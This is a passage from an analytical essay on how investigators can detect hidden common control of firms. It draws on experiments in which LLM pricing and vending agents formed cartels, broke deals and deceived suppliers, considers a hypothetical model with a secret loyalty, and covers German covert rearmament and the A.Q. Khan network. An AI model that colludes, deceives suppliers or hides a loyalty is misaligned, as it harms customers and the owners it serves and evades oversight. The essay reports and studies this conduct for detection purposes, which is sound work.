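Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

When all four firms ran Claude, they achieved 79 per cent of the gain, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for DeepSeek and none for GPT. The GPT agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, which drove customers away.

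Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Only markets with one firm per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in them, because Gemini opened at a high price, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Using the same model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coordination.

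How a firm sets up its agent also affects its prices, so two workshops with the same model might behave quite differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. When agents instead received a summary and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

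Researchers disagree about whether instructions can prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents to maximise profit but avoid collusion cut their gain to about zero. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

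### Rival vending machines

The experiments by Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop Andon Market, are closer to ordinary business because the agents do more than set prices. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, manages stock and deals with complaints. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other, but each has its own score.

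Several Claude models formed cartels in Andon Labs' tests. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised one that raised the price of water to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one instance it also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. If the plan had worked, a supply contract would have put two competing machines under common direction without any change of ownership.

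Firms in a cartel may undercut each other, which a single controller that owned them all would have no reason to do. In a July 2026 test with simulated vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and when Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it (Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 agreements during the test, Sol two and Kimi one.

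Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, though all three newer models deceived suppliers.

These results come from only a few games, and the instructions may have encouraged bad behaviour. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing, notes that one version of the Arena threatened unprofitable agents with shutdown. Still, the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that a new version of a model can change how a whole group of firms behaves. If all twenty workshops had the same vendor and received an update on the same day, they might well stop selling to outsiders in the same week.

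### The same-model problem

Similar conduct is good evidence of a common controller only if it would be unlikely without one. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with a common controller / probability without one).

Suppose that one in a thousand groups of twenty workshops has a hidden controller, and that such a controller has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the group's outside sales in a given year. If the other groups use many different models and have different costs, perhaps only one in 100,000 of them would have all its workshops stop in the same week by chance. An investigator who saw such a halt could be about 98 per cent confident that the group had a common controller.

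Now suppose that all the workshops run the same model, and that an update or a jump in copper prices would cause the same halt in one group in twenty. The halt is then only ten times as likely with a common controller as without one, and the probability of a controller is about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on what independent firms would have done. Counting more workshops adds little evidence if their copies of the model make the same decision for the same reason.

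An investigator should therefore look for comparable firms outside the group. If washing-machine factories in another country use the same model and also turned away new customers that week, the workshops' halt can be explained without a hidden controller. If those factories carried on as usual, the investigator has more reason to suspect one, though the firms could also have acted differently because they set up their agents differently.

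### Evidence that discriminates better

An independent workshop has little reason to sacrifice profit for another firm, for example by turning away its best customer to leave copper for another workshop. If it does this repeatedly and gets nothing in return, the two workshops are much more likely to have a common controller.

However, low profits alone can mislead. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised the price and then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. An analyst who looked only at the accounts might have thought Gemini was working for its rivals. Firms that divide up a market also give up sales, hoping to get something back. A sacrifice is more telling if the workshop could not expect to recover it through higher prices or a return favour.

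**Reacting to information that only one firm had.** An investigator could tell only the first workshop that a certain magnet supplier is about to close. If the other nineteen drop that supplier the same afternoon, someone or something is passing information between them. Repeating the test with a different workshop and supplier would make coincidence less likely.

Information could pass between the workshops without a controller. They might exchange it directly, or buy a service that pools its customers' data. Keppo and colleagues mention the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which concerned information-sharing that could help competitors coordinate. A model could also spread information if its vendor trained it on customers' queries, so Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of training. An investigator would have to rule out such channels before concluding that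 somebody was giving orders.

**Shared payments and credentials.** One account that pays the directors of all twenty workshops, or one login that can rewrite every agent's instructions, is far stronger evidence of common control than similar price lists. Honest firms may also share an accountant or rent their agents from the same service company, so the test is whether the shared item gives somebody the power to decide. A login that can stop production is close to direct evidence of control, but one that only reads stock levels proves little. Investigators usually need legal powers to obtain these records, whereas anyone can collect prices.

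Several pieces of evidence together can overcome the same-model problem. In the example above, a finding that was fifty times as likely with a common controller as without one would raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 33 per cent, and a second such finding would raise it to 96 per cent. This calculation requires the findings to be independent, so two signs that came from one shared software service should not count twice.

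The hardest case to detect is a model with a secret loyalty, because the firms using it would have independent owners and no shared login. A secretly loyal model would keep favouring the same buyer, even at the owners' expense, whereas a flaw in the model or a rise in copper prices would help different buyers at different times.

### False accusations and copies of one model

If the probability of a hidden controller is 1 per cent, an investigator who accused every group of firms that stopped selling in the same week would be wrong about 99 times in 100. An accused workshop might lose its bank accounts and customers. Its owner would struggle to prove that no hidden controller exists, especially if she can't explain why her agent turned customers away. False alarms would also take up time that analysts need for early warning. Competition authorities already face this problem, and courts generally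 do not accept parallel conduct alone as proof of an agreement. It seems reasonable to treat a simultaneous halt as grounds for requesting payment records and agent logs, but not for seizing a factory.

Some of these difficulties might disappear if the law treated all copies of a model as one actor. Cartel law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, so copies that coordinate without one may escape it. Copies that value one another's success would also arguably count as a single agent in the thick sense of identity.

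But a rule that treated copies of a model as a single economic unit would make coordination between them lawful, because a single unit cannot form a cartel with itself. Under takeover rules, two unrelated funds that each held 16 per cent of a company might have to bid for the rest of it because they used the same model. The rule would also rest on the assumption that copies cooperate, but Lee's GPT agents could not settle on a price, and Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can compete or coordinate depending on its setup.

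Holding each firm responsible for its own agent avoids these results. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Holding firms responsible would give owners a reason to check what their agents do, but it would not reveal whether the firms had a common controller.

The Takeover Panel's presumption may be a better starting point. Regulators could presume common direction when the same party can change the instructions of several firms' agents, and let the firms rebut this by showing that each owner sets the instructions and can switch to another provider. A service company that ran agents for forty honest factories could probably rebut the presumption if its contracts left those decisions to the owners. But the test could probably also clear twenty workshops whose model had a secret loyalty, since each owner would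 truthfully say that nobody else was giving the agent orders.

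## German rearmament through foreign companies, 1919–1935

After the First World War, the German army and navy backed weapons work at companies in the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Spain and the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors had no right to go. This case is an unusually good test of how much hidden control can delay a warning, because the Allies captured many German records in 1945, and historians can compare what the companies did with what foreign governments knew at the time.

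### What the treaty banned and who checked

The Treaty of Versailles took effect on 10 January 1920. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000, and it banned military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. Only approved factories could make arms, and Germany could neither import nor export them.

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission supervised the German army's disarmament, and separate commissions supervised the navy's and that of military aircraft. The treaty articles in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let inspectors visit "any point whatever in German territory" and demand documents from the government. The air commission finished in 1922, although a smaller committee continued until 1926. The naval commission closed on 30 September 1924 and the military one on 31 January 1927.

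*Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, describes a thorough search by too few people. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. By 1924 the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories, and they found about twice as many arms facilities as Germany had reported. They destroyed gun lathes and shell presses, but much of the machinery was dual-use. General Bingham, who led the work on armaments, said that the machines for making sporting rifles and military rifles were practically the same.

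The inspectors' count of existing weapons was also incomplete. Admiral Raeder, who became head of the navy in 1928, testified after the war that the army had given the navy receipts for scrapping surplus ships' guns but kept most of them (Nuremberg Trials Project). In February 1927, military chiefs told the cabinet that the army had about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 illegal machine guns. However, the army had only enough ammunition for one day of battle and no tanks or heavy artillery, so the commission was right that Germany could not fight a major war.

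### The submarine office in The Hague

In July 1922 three German shipbuilders, Krupp's Germaniawerft, AG Weser and AG Vulcan, founded a Dutch design company, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). Hans Techel, who had designed submarines for Krupp, led the technical work. The naval commission had closed by the time the designers moved from Kiel to The Hague in 1925.

The shipbuilders legally owned IvS, and the German navy subsidised it to keep the designers together and their knowledge current. Control was divided, because foreign customers decided which boats they wanted, while the navy's support also let IvS develop boats that no foreign navy had ordered. IvS was a front company, but a visitor to its office would have found engineers working on genuine export contracts.

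The first contract was for Turkey. The Fijenoord yard in Rotterdam built two submarines of about 500 tons to an IvS design and delivered them in 1928. Finland ordered three boats of similar size and a much smaller one for Lake Ladoga, and Finnish yards built them. These designs drew heavily on German wartime boats, but they gave the engineers practice and a respectable reason to work on submarines.

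Two later boats were prototypes for Germany, although on paper each was a private shipyard's product for sale. The Echevarrieta shipyard in Cádiz built the first, *E-1*, in 1929–30 with the German navy's backing. Spain did not buy it, and the yard sold it to Turkey in 1935. The Crichton-Vulcan yard in Turku began the second in March 1931 and launched it in May 1933. German crews tested this 250-ton boat before it joined the Finnish navy in 1936 as *Vesikko*.

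According to Burns and Urquidi, the Cádiz boat became the model for *U-25* and *U-26*, and the Finnish design for *U-1* to *U-24*. IvS's work also contributed to the Type VII, the most numerous German submarine of the Second World War. Hitler approved the assembly of twelve submarines at the start of 1935, and *U-1* entered service on 29 June, eleven days after an agreement with Britain had made German submarines acceptable again. By comparison, the Finnish prototype had taken more than two years just to reach launch.

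German shipyards had no submarines in 1930, but an analyst could not have told from that how quickly Germany could start building them.

Proving that the navy was behind IvS might not have helped the inspectors much either. Burns and Urquidi think that making forbidden weapons abroad through private firms was probably a legal way around the treaty, even if the military subsidized the firms. They may be right about the wording, since the treaty mostly restricted what Germany did at home. But a government looking for warning signs rather than violations would still have wanted to know who was paying the designers.

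### Guns, aircraft and training grounds

The army and the arms manufacturers had several other sites abroad.

| Site | Legal owner | Controller | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bofors, Sweden | Mostly Swedish shareholders; Krupp held about a third | Disputed, but Krupp directed its own designers there | Artillery designs and prototypes |
| Solothurn, Switzerland | Rheinmetall, from 1929 | Rheinmetall | Machine guns and anti-tank rifles |
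| Fili, near Moscow | Soviet state, which granted Junkers a concession | Junkers, with money from the German army | Military aircraft |
| Lipetsk, Soviet Union | Soviet state | German army, with Soviet consent | Trained airmen and aircraft tests |
| Kama, near Kazan | Soviet state | German and Soviet armies | Trained tank crews and tank tests |
| Trotsk, near Samara | A German-Soviet company | German army and Soviet authorities | Poison gas, with little success |

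Krupp obtained its stake in Bofors largely in exchange for patents and licences. Burns and Urquidi write that Krupp controlled Bofors from 1925 to 1935, which seems too strong if the only evidence is that Krupp held a third of the shares. But Krupp could develop guns there without controlling the whole company. Krupp designed and tested at least eight new artillery prototypes in this period, some at Bofors and others in Berlin and Essen.

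Solothurn's ownership was easier to trace. The German state had held a majority of Rheinmetall since 1925, so a chain of shareholdings linked the Swiss factory to the government that had signed the treaty. Solothurn's MG 30 machine gun was a forerunner of the MG 34 that German infantry carried in the Second World War.

German aircraft makers used the same method. Junkers had plants in the Soviet Union and Sweden, and Heinkel also had a Swedish branch. Dornier worked in Switzerland and Rohrbach in Denmark. The German armed forces could follow new designs through these firms without owning a forbidden aircraft.

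The Soviet sites were harder to discover because the host government also wanted secrecy. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, had sent the former Turkish minister Enver Pasha to Russia in 1919, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. A secret army section reached a preliminary agreement with Junkers in March 1922. The army also created a front company, GEFU ("Society for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises"), which had offices in Berlin and Moscow and paid for work such as the gas plant at Trotsk. The plant closed in 1925 after disputes with the Soviet side.

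The flying school at Lipetsk was more successful. About 120 fighter pilots trained there up to 1933, along with nearly 100 observers up to 1930. The army spent around two million marks on the school, out of the nearly ten million it budgeted for flying. The school mainly produced trained people, who could return to Germany without anything for an inspector to find.

An investigator who traced GEFU to the German army would still have had to work out whether the army was acting for the government or deceiving it. In 1922 Seeckt wrote of the Soviet negotiations that "even the official knowledge of the German government must be entirely excluded". But the leading members of each cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of the army's secret work, and some actively supported it.

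### Mefo bills

Hitler came to power in January 1933 and needed to pay for a much larger programme without showing the cost in the public budget. That May, Krupp, Siemens, Gutehoffnungshütte and Rheinmetall formed the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or Mefo, with a capital of just one million Reichsmarks. It did no research. The four manufacturers legally owned it, but the Defence Ministry and the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, each appointed one of its two directors and jointly controlled it.

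Mefo's purpose was to accept bills, which are written promises to pay a certain sum on a certain date. The scheme worked as follows:

1. An arms manufacturer delivered weapons and drew a bill on Mefo for the price.
2. Mefo accepted the bill, so that on paper Mefo owed the money and the government did not.
3. The manufacturer sold the bill to a bank for cash.
4. The bank kept the bill to earn interest or, near the end of its term, sold it to the Reichsbank.
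5. When the bill fell due, Mefo could extend it, which postponed the government's payment.

Banks trusted the bills because the state backed them. Mefo issued almost 5 billion Reichsmarks of them by spring 1936 and about 12 billion by spring 1938, or 12,000 times its capital. The previous government had financed public works with similar bills in 1932, but using them to keep military spending out of the published accounts was new.

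The navy also had a hidden budget. In *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*, a secret history for the naval command, Schuessler (1937) wrote that the new government greatly increased the navy's special budget. It also dispensed with the body that had helped supervise secret spending.

Not knowing who controls a company can therefore lead to measurement errors. Anyone who took Mefo for a private research firm would have left its bills out of their estimate of Germany's military spending. But the money bought physical goods, which were harder to hide. In November 1933 the French General Staff was already worried about an "enormous" increase in Germany's imports of raw materials for war. It had also learned that eighteen aircraft factories were working again.

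### How the secrets came out

Business failures led to the two biggest exposures. Junkers lost heavily at Fili and quarrelled with the army over who should cover the losses. Its complaints reached members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, including shipments of shells to Germany. The Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann set out the accusations in the Reichstag on 16 December, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day.

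On 11 December, between the newspaper report and the speech, Germany and the Allies announced that the control commission would leave at the end of January, and the revelations did not change this plan.

The second scandal concerned Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the navy's transport division and had managed the navy's secret funds since 1923. Lohmann invested the money in several companies. One of them, Severa, gave refresher courses to naval observers and trained young officers. Another, the film company Phoebus, was supposed to spread patriotic propaganda. When Phoebus went bankrupt in 1927, journalists and creditors traced its money to the navy. Lohmann lost his post, and the defence minister and the head of the navy resigned in 1928.

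Schuessler's history has a section on Lohmann's companies at home and abroad. Its table of contents, which prosecutors read to the Nuremberg tribunal, describes the navy as arming "behind the back of the Reich Government" in the early 1920s (PHDN 1945). In the preface, the navy takes credit for creating "the primary condition for a later rearmament" (PHDN 1945). These passages prove intent but probably exaggerate what the navy achieved. Burns and Urquidi note that the book was written to answer Nazis who accused the navy of not resisting the treaty hard enough.

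The programme continued despite the Lohmann affair. In 1928 a new cabinet took responsibility for the secret spending and put it under closer supervision. The shipyards built both submarine prototypes after the scandal.

### What foreign governments knew

The first hint of submarine work came in 1920, before IvS existed, when the naval commission found a German firm making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer. German officials refused to let the commission see the drawings. The inspectors reported a violation, though the treaty, which banned Germany from building or acquiring submarines, did not clearly ban it from exporting parts for them.

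In June 1925 the Allies sent Germany a list of thirteen violations. Almost all concerned activities inside the country, such as military training for the police and factories that had not converted to civilian work, and the list had no heading for foreign subsidiaries. The control commission also accused Germany of obstruction and of hiding surplus arms in its report, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925).

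By the time the military commission left, few informed people thought Germany had complied fully. The Spectator (1927) noted that Germany had formally met its obligations. Time's *Momentous Transition* stated that Marshal Foch, the French head of the Allied military committee, had declared Germany disarmed although he knew better than anyone that this was untrue. In the magazine's view, the Allies had sensibly accepted a Germany too weak to threaten France.

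Some later evidence was in public documents. In January 1929, Foch's committee found that Rohrbach was advertising military aircraft in its catalogue and planned to build them in Copenhagen. The committee complained to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that oversaw the treaty. Britain had already refused to join such protests, arguing that supervision was now the League of Nations' job, but the League never inspected anything in Germany.

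By January 1930, the British government knew that Germany was using foreign firms to evade the arms laws. In a report on Germany, General Milne, the head of the British army, considered this "accepted policy", mainly for experiments in design. He had information about German military manufacturing in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland, and knew of a Swedish firm that was building armoured vehicles for the German army. He did not think the German army was yet a threat to peace, but believed it was laying the foundations for a large expansion.

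Two years later Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, reported that German-Soviet military cooperation was continuing. He thought the danger was not imminent but was "throwing its shadow ahead". He also sympathised with some of the evasions and argued that petty restrictions produced them.

The number of weapons supports both men's judgement. In 1931 the German army had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. As late as March 1933 it had only enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. The foreign companies had mostly supplied designs, prototypes and experience, which shortened the time Germany would need once it decided to build weapons in large numbers. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another 100 in 1934.

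### Deceived or unwilling to act

The case that Germany deceived its neighbours is strongest for the Soviet sites. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the control commission discovered every significant evasion, but this is hard to reconcile with their own account of the Soviet collaboration, which began by 1922 and became public only in 1926. They also acknowledge that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians to find. For about four years, hidden control probably deprived the Allies of an important warning.

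The deception scholar Barton Whaley divided German policy between the wars into three phases with different aims. CIA's *Long Term Deception* accepts this division for historians but warns that an intelligence analyst can't treat the phases separately. A British analyst in 1938 who began with Hitler's rise to power would have missed the years in which Germany preserved its knowledge of military aviation. The warning also applies to IvS, an office that looked much less important in 1925 than it did ten years later.

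In March 1935, Germany's aim also changed from hiding its strength to exaggerating it. Until the Saar region voted to rejoin Germany that January, Hitler had reason to fear that openly violating the Treaty of Versailles would lead France to occupy the region. In March he announced that Germany already had an air force and would expand its army to 36 divisions.

French estimates of German strength were already rising. In October 1933 the French General Staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, which Burns and Urquidi consider quite accurate. The following February, Marshal Pétain told the government that Germany had 840,000 trained men. Such figures included members of the Nazi party's paramilitary groups, many of whom had only part-time training. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the French did not realise how much stronger their own army was, so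 their government was more cautious than it needed to be.

The evidence that governments knew and chose not to act is stronger for the years after 1930. Intelligence services looked harder once Hitler was in power, according to a New York Journal of Books review of *Spying on the Reich*, a history of prewar espionage. On 4 August 1933 France sent Britain a file on German rearmament and asked for comments. The War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of the evidence, but the Foreign Office spent months avoiding a reply.

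The foreign secretary, John Simon, first said that an investigation might upset disarmament talks in Geneva. In December he said that Britain's information came from secret sources and could not support definite public charges. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League would bring Britain and France into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped it. About three months later, the Foreign Office admitted internally that it had been "inclined to ignore" the violations while it hoped for a general disarmament treaty.

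Simon's point about secret sources has some weight. A spy's report can convince a minister even if it can't be used before the League, and the control commission, which could have produced official evidence, had gone. Publishable evidence of who was responsible might have made inaction more embarrassing. But France had asked only to compare evidence privately, and Britain was reluctant to do even that. Many British officials also thought the treaty unfair, and better evidence of violations would not have changed that view.

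The loss of warning about submarines can be roughly dated. IvS began work in 1922, and by January 1930, almost five and a half years before *U-1* entered service, the British General Staff knew about German military manufacturing in both the Netherlands and Finland. Missing attribution may have deprived the Allies of several years of warning before 1930, especially about work in the Soviet Union, but they still had enough time to respond. Governments let most of that time pass without using what they knew, so on this record, more warning was wasted through lack of will to act than was lost through missing attribution or missing measurement.

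## The A.Q. Khan network and nuclear purchasing through front companies

The German army used foreign companies to develop weapons that it could not build at home. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment project, used foreign companies to buy equipment that Western governments did not want Pakistan to have, and later to sell it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya opened its nuclear programme to inspectors in December 2003, which let investigators trace some of its orders to the factories that filled them.

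A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One machine produces very little, so a plant needs thousands. Each has about a hundred different components, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. The buyer also needs metals, motors, power supplies, vacuum equipment and machine tools. Exporters watch a few items closely, such as the rotating parts, but many others resemble parts for oil drilling, water treatment or cars. A supplier can make these without knowing what they are for.

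### From Almelo to Dubai

Khan worked at a uranium enrichment plant in Almelo, the Netherlands, until 1975. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) quotes a newspaper report that Khan left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints". The lists may have been as useful as the blueprints, because they showed which European firms could make the parts. Khan soon became director of Pakistan's secret enrichment project at Kahuta, which bought equipment through middlemen, many of them European.

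Some of these suppliers had a good idea of what they were helping to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that British customs investigators asked Peter Griffin, a long-time supplier, how he could help Pakistan get the bomb. Griffin recalled replying that the world was safer if "everybody's got a big stick". He denies involvement in any weapons programme. According to a report covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he said British prosecutors had dropped their case against him for lack of evidence.

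From 1987 the network also sold centrifuge technology. Iran was the first major customer, and in the mid-1990s it received about 500 centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's programme. Khan offered Iraq help in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000.

It is still unclear whom Khan was selling for. He confessed in February 2004, said that he had acted alone, and received a conditional pardon. Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts doubt that he acted alone and think he was protecting the government. If successive governments approved the sales, the Pakistani state controlled them; otherwise, it owned the laboratory but did not control what Khan did with its technology.

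### How Libya ordered a million parts

Libyan officials first met Khan in January 1984 and declined his offer because they lacked the trained people, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Libya returned to the network in 1995 and received 20 assembled older-type centrifuges in 1997. After two samples of a newer type arrived in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000. The order required about a million components, and Albright and Hinderstein think the plant could have supplied roughly ten weapons a year. The network divided the work among firms in 13 countries.

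B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, organised much of the production. He ran his family's computer company, SMB Group, in Dubai, and had met Khan while selling air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes how Tahir brought a business plan in 2001 to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. He said he wanted components for the oil and gas industry. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit.

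Tahir also supplied a technical consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who imported machines and set up the factory. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not subject to export controls, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. Tinner took back each drawing once the staff had finished the component, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

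Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. One earlier packing list named a different Dubai company, but Tinner had the goods sent to a third company. The police found no document at SCOPE that mentioned Libya.

| Firm or ship | Owner | Who placed the order | Who knew the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's laboratory | Pakistani state | Libya, through Khan | Khan; the government's knowledge is disputed |
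| Aluminium supplier, Singapore | German parent company | SCOPE, on Tinner's advice | No evidence that the supplier did |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | Scomi Group | Tahir | Tahir and apparently Tinner, but not the managers |
| Aryash Trading, Dubai | Unclear | Tahir | Tahir |
| *BBC China*, the ship to Libya | German company | Tahir | No evidence that the owner did |

SCOPE's owners and staff thought they were doing ordinary work for an ordinary customer, so it was not a front company. Tahir used a supply contract and a consultant to decide what it made. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) describes Khan's operation as having taken over the factory, which is accurate for the factory's output but not for its shares. Newspapers have disagreed about who owned those shares. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) called SCOPE a company controlled by the prime minister's son, while The Express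 Tribune wrote that Tahir owned the factory. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that the son had a stake in Scomi Group.

That family connection is a reason to treat the police's clearance of SCOPE with some care. However, Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware of the network. Malaysian nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the finished parts belonged to a centrifuge, so a manager of a small machine shop could easily have missed what they were for.

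Other manufacturers knew more about what their products were for. Johan Meyer of Tradefin, a South African company that made gas-handling equipment, admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant.

### The seizure at Taranto

SCOPE's fourth shipment left Dubai on the *BBC China*. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reports that the ship's papers listed the cargo as "used machine parts". On 4 October 2003, with German and Italian consent, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. RUSI cites an account in which officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted.

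The wooden boxes inside still had SCOPE's logo on them. The police listed nine kinds of component, totalling 25,442 pieces, or about 2.5 per cent of the million Libya ordered.

The ship also carried centrifuge parts from Turkey, which went on to Libya because nobody had told the searchers about them. Tahir told police that he sent another Turkish shipment through Dubai two weeks later. The Business Recorder reports that American and British intelligence also missed a shipment that arrived the following March. Investigators could evidently know who was behind one supply line without discovering all the others.

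### Matrix Churchill: buying the factory itself

Iraq went further than Libya and secretly bought a manufacturer. On 23 October 1987 a company called TMG Engineering acquired a struggling toolmaker in Coventry, soon renamed Matrix Churchill. According to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, another company, TDG, held 89 per cent of TMG, and four Matrix Churchill directors held the other 11 per cent through their own company. Safa al Habobi, who led Iraq's military purchasing, chaired TDG, TMG and Matrix Churchill.

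The shareholdings could be traced directly to TDG, but the buyers hid who controlled it. Matrix Churchill told the public and Western governments that its new owners were European and Middle Eastern investors, although its senior staff knew that Iraq was in control.

The purchase gave Iraq more than a supplier of lathes. Matrix Churchill's workshops made over 600 centrifuge components from Iraqi drawings in 1989 and early 1990. A new division designed and equipped civilian and military factories in Iraq. TMG also acquired the firm's American sales company, which became a purchasing office and handled over 180 Iraqi enquiries. By the end of 1992, inspectors in Iraq had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools, 50 of them in the missile programme, and were looking for another 100.

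Khan's method left fewer people who could expose the buyer. At SCOPE, perhaps only Tinner knew what the parts were for. At Matrix Churchill, several senior people knew, and two of them, Paul Henderson and Mark Gutteridge, passed information and drawings to British intelligence.

Britain let most of the exports go ahead anyway. Officials wanted to protect their sources, feared losing business to other European countries, and underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Junior ministers had also begun to interpret the export guidelines more liberally without telling Parliament or the customs service, according to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*. Customs then prosecuted Matrix Churchill's executives for deceiving the licensing officials. The case collapsed in November 1992, when the defence showed that the government had known the true purpose of the exports and encouraged them.

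The government later stressed that an official inquiry had cleared it of licensing guns, tanks or ammunition for Iraq (Hansard 1996). This is a weak defence for machine tools, since Iraq used them to make its own weapons. Nearly three years passed between the takeover and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and for much of that time Britain knew who controlled the factory.

### Watching before acting

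Western governments had received hints about Khan's sales for years. Intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, and UN inspectors discovered the offer to Iraq in the mid-1990s. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation, intelligence showed by early 2000 that Khan was discussing sales to countries of concern. A US presidential commission's *Case Study* on Libya says the Americans also knew by then of centrifuge shipments bound there. The study calls the penetration of Khan's network critical to understanding Libya's programme.

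OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* summarises a press account in which the CIA had penetrated SCOPE and satellites tracked the cargo to Dubai. The account is second-hand, but RUSI also mentions informants inside the network.

Shipping and payment records were most useful after the seizure, when IAEA inspectors compared them with interviews and with the equipment in Libya to check what Libyan officials told them. Before the seizure, an investigator with only SCOPE's files could have traced the parts to a trading company in Dubai but no further.

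According to Tobey, George Tenet, then head of the CIA, defended the decision to wait by arguing that acting on the first evidence would have removed only the top of the network and let it grow back. The CIA instead traced the network's finances, front companies and factories until it could act against all of them. In September 2003, days before the seizure, Tenet showed Pakistan's president blueprints that Khan had sold, so that Pakistan could act before Khan fled. The seizure then helped persuade Libya to admit inspectors and give up its programme.

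Critics say this came far too late. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, says the United States had tracked Khan for over two decades but made little attempt to break up his network, because it put short-term cooperation with Pakistan first. According to Dawn, a British customs investigator, Atif Amin, found evidence in 2000 that the network was supplying Libya, but the intelligence service MI6 took him off the case.

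The criticism is strongest for the years before 2000, when governments mostly neglected the hints they had. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network's help. RUSI cites researchers who question whether a determined state needs such a supplier, but the help probably at least saved Iran time.

Waiting from 2000 to 2003 is easier to defend. Libya never received the rotating parts for its new centrifuges, and Albright and Hinderstein estimate that it needed another four or five years to assemble the plant. The main harm from waiting was the spread of information. Libya received documents on the design of a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002, when the CIA was already inside the network. The IAEA found that members of the network held sensitive designs in electronic form, which anyone could have copied. Governments can't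 be sure of recovering every copy of these files, even if they can still seize centrifuge parts years later.

### What a count of machine tools would have shown

SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and a few lathes, saws and other machines of the kind used to make car parts, yet Albright and Hinderstein credit it with 15 per cent of all the components destined for Libya. A full list of its machines would have given inspectors no reason to suspect a nuclear programme.

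Measuring Libya's own industry misled American analysts for a time. Until 1999 they regarded Libya as incompetent because it lacked high-technology industry and trained scientists. They were largely right about what Libya itself could make, but it was using productive capacity in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa.

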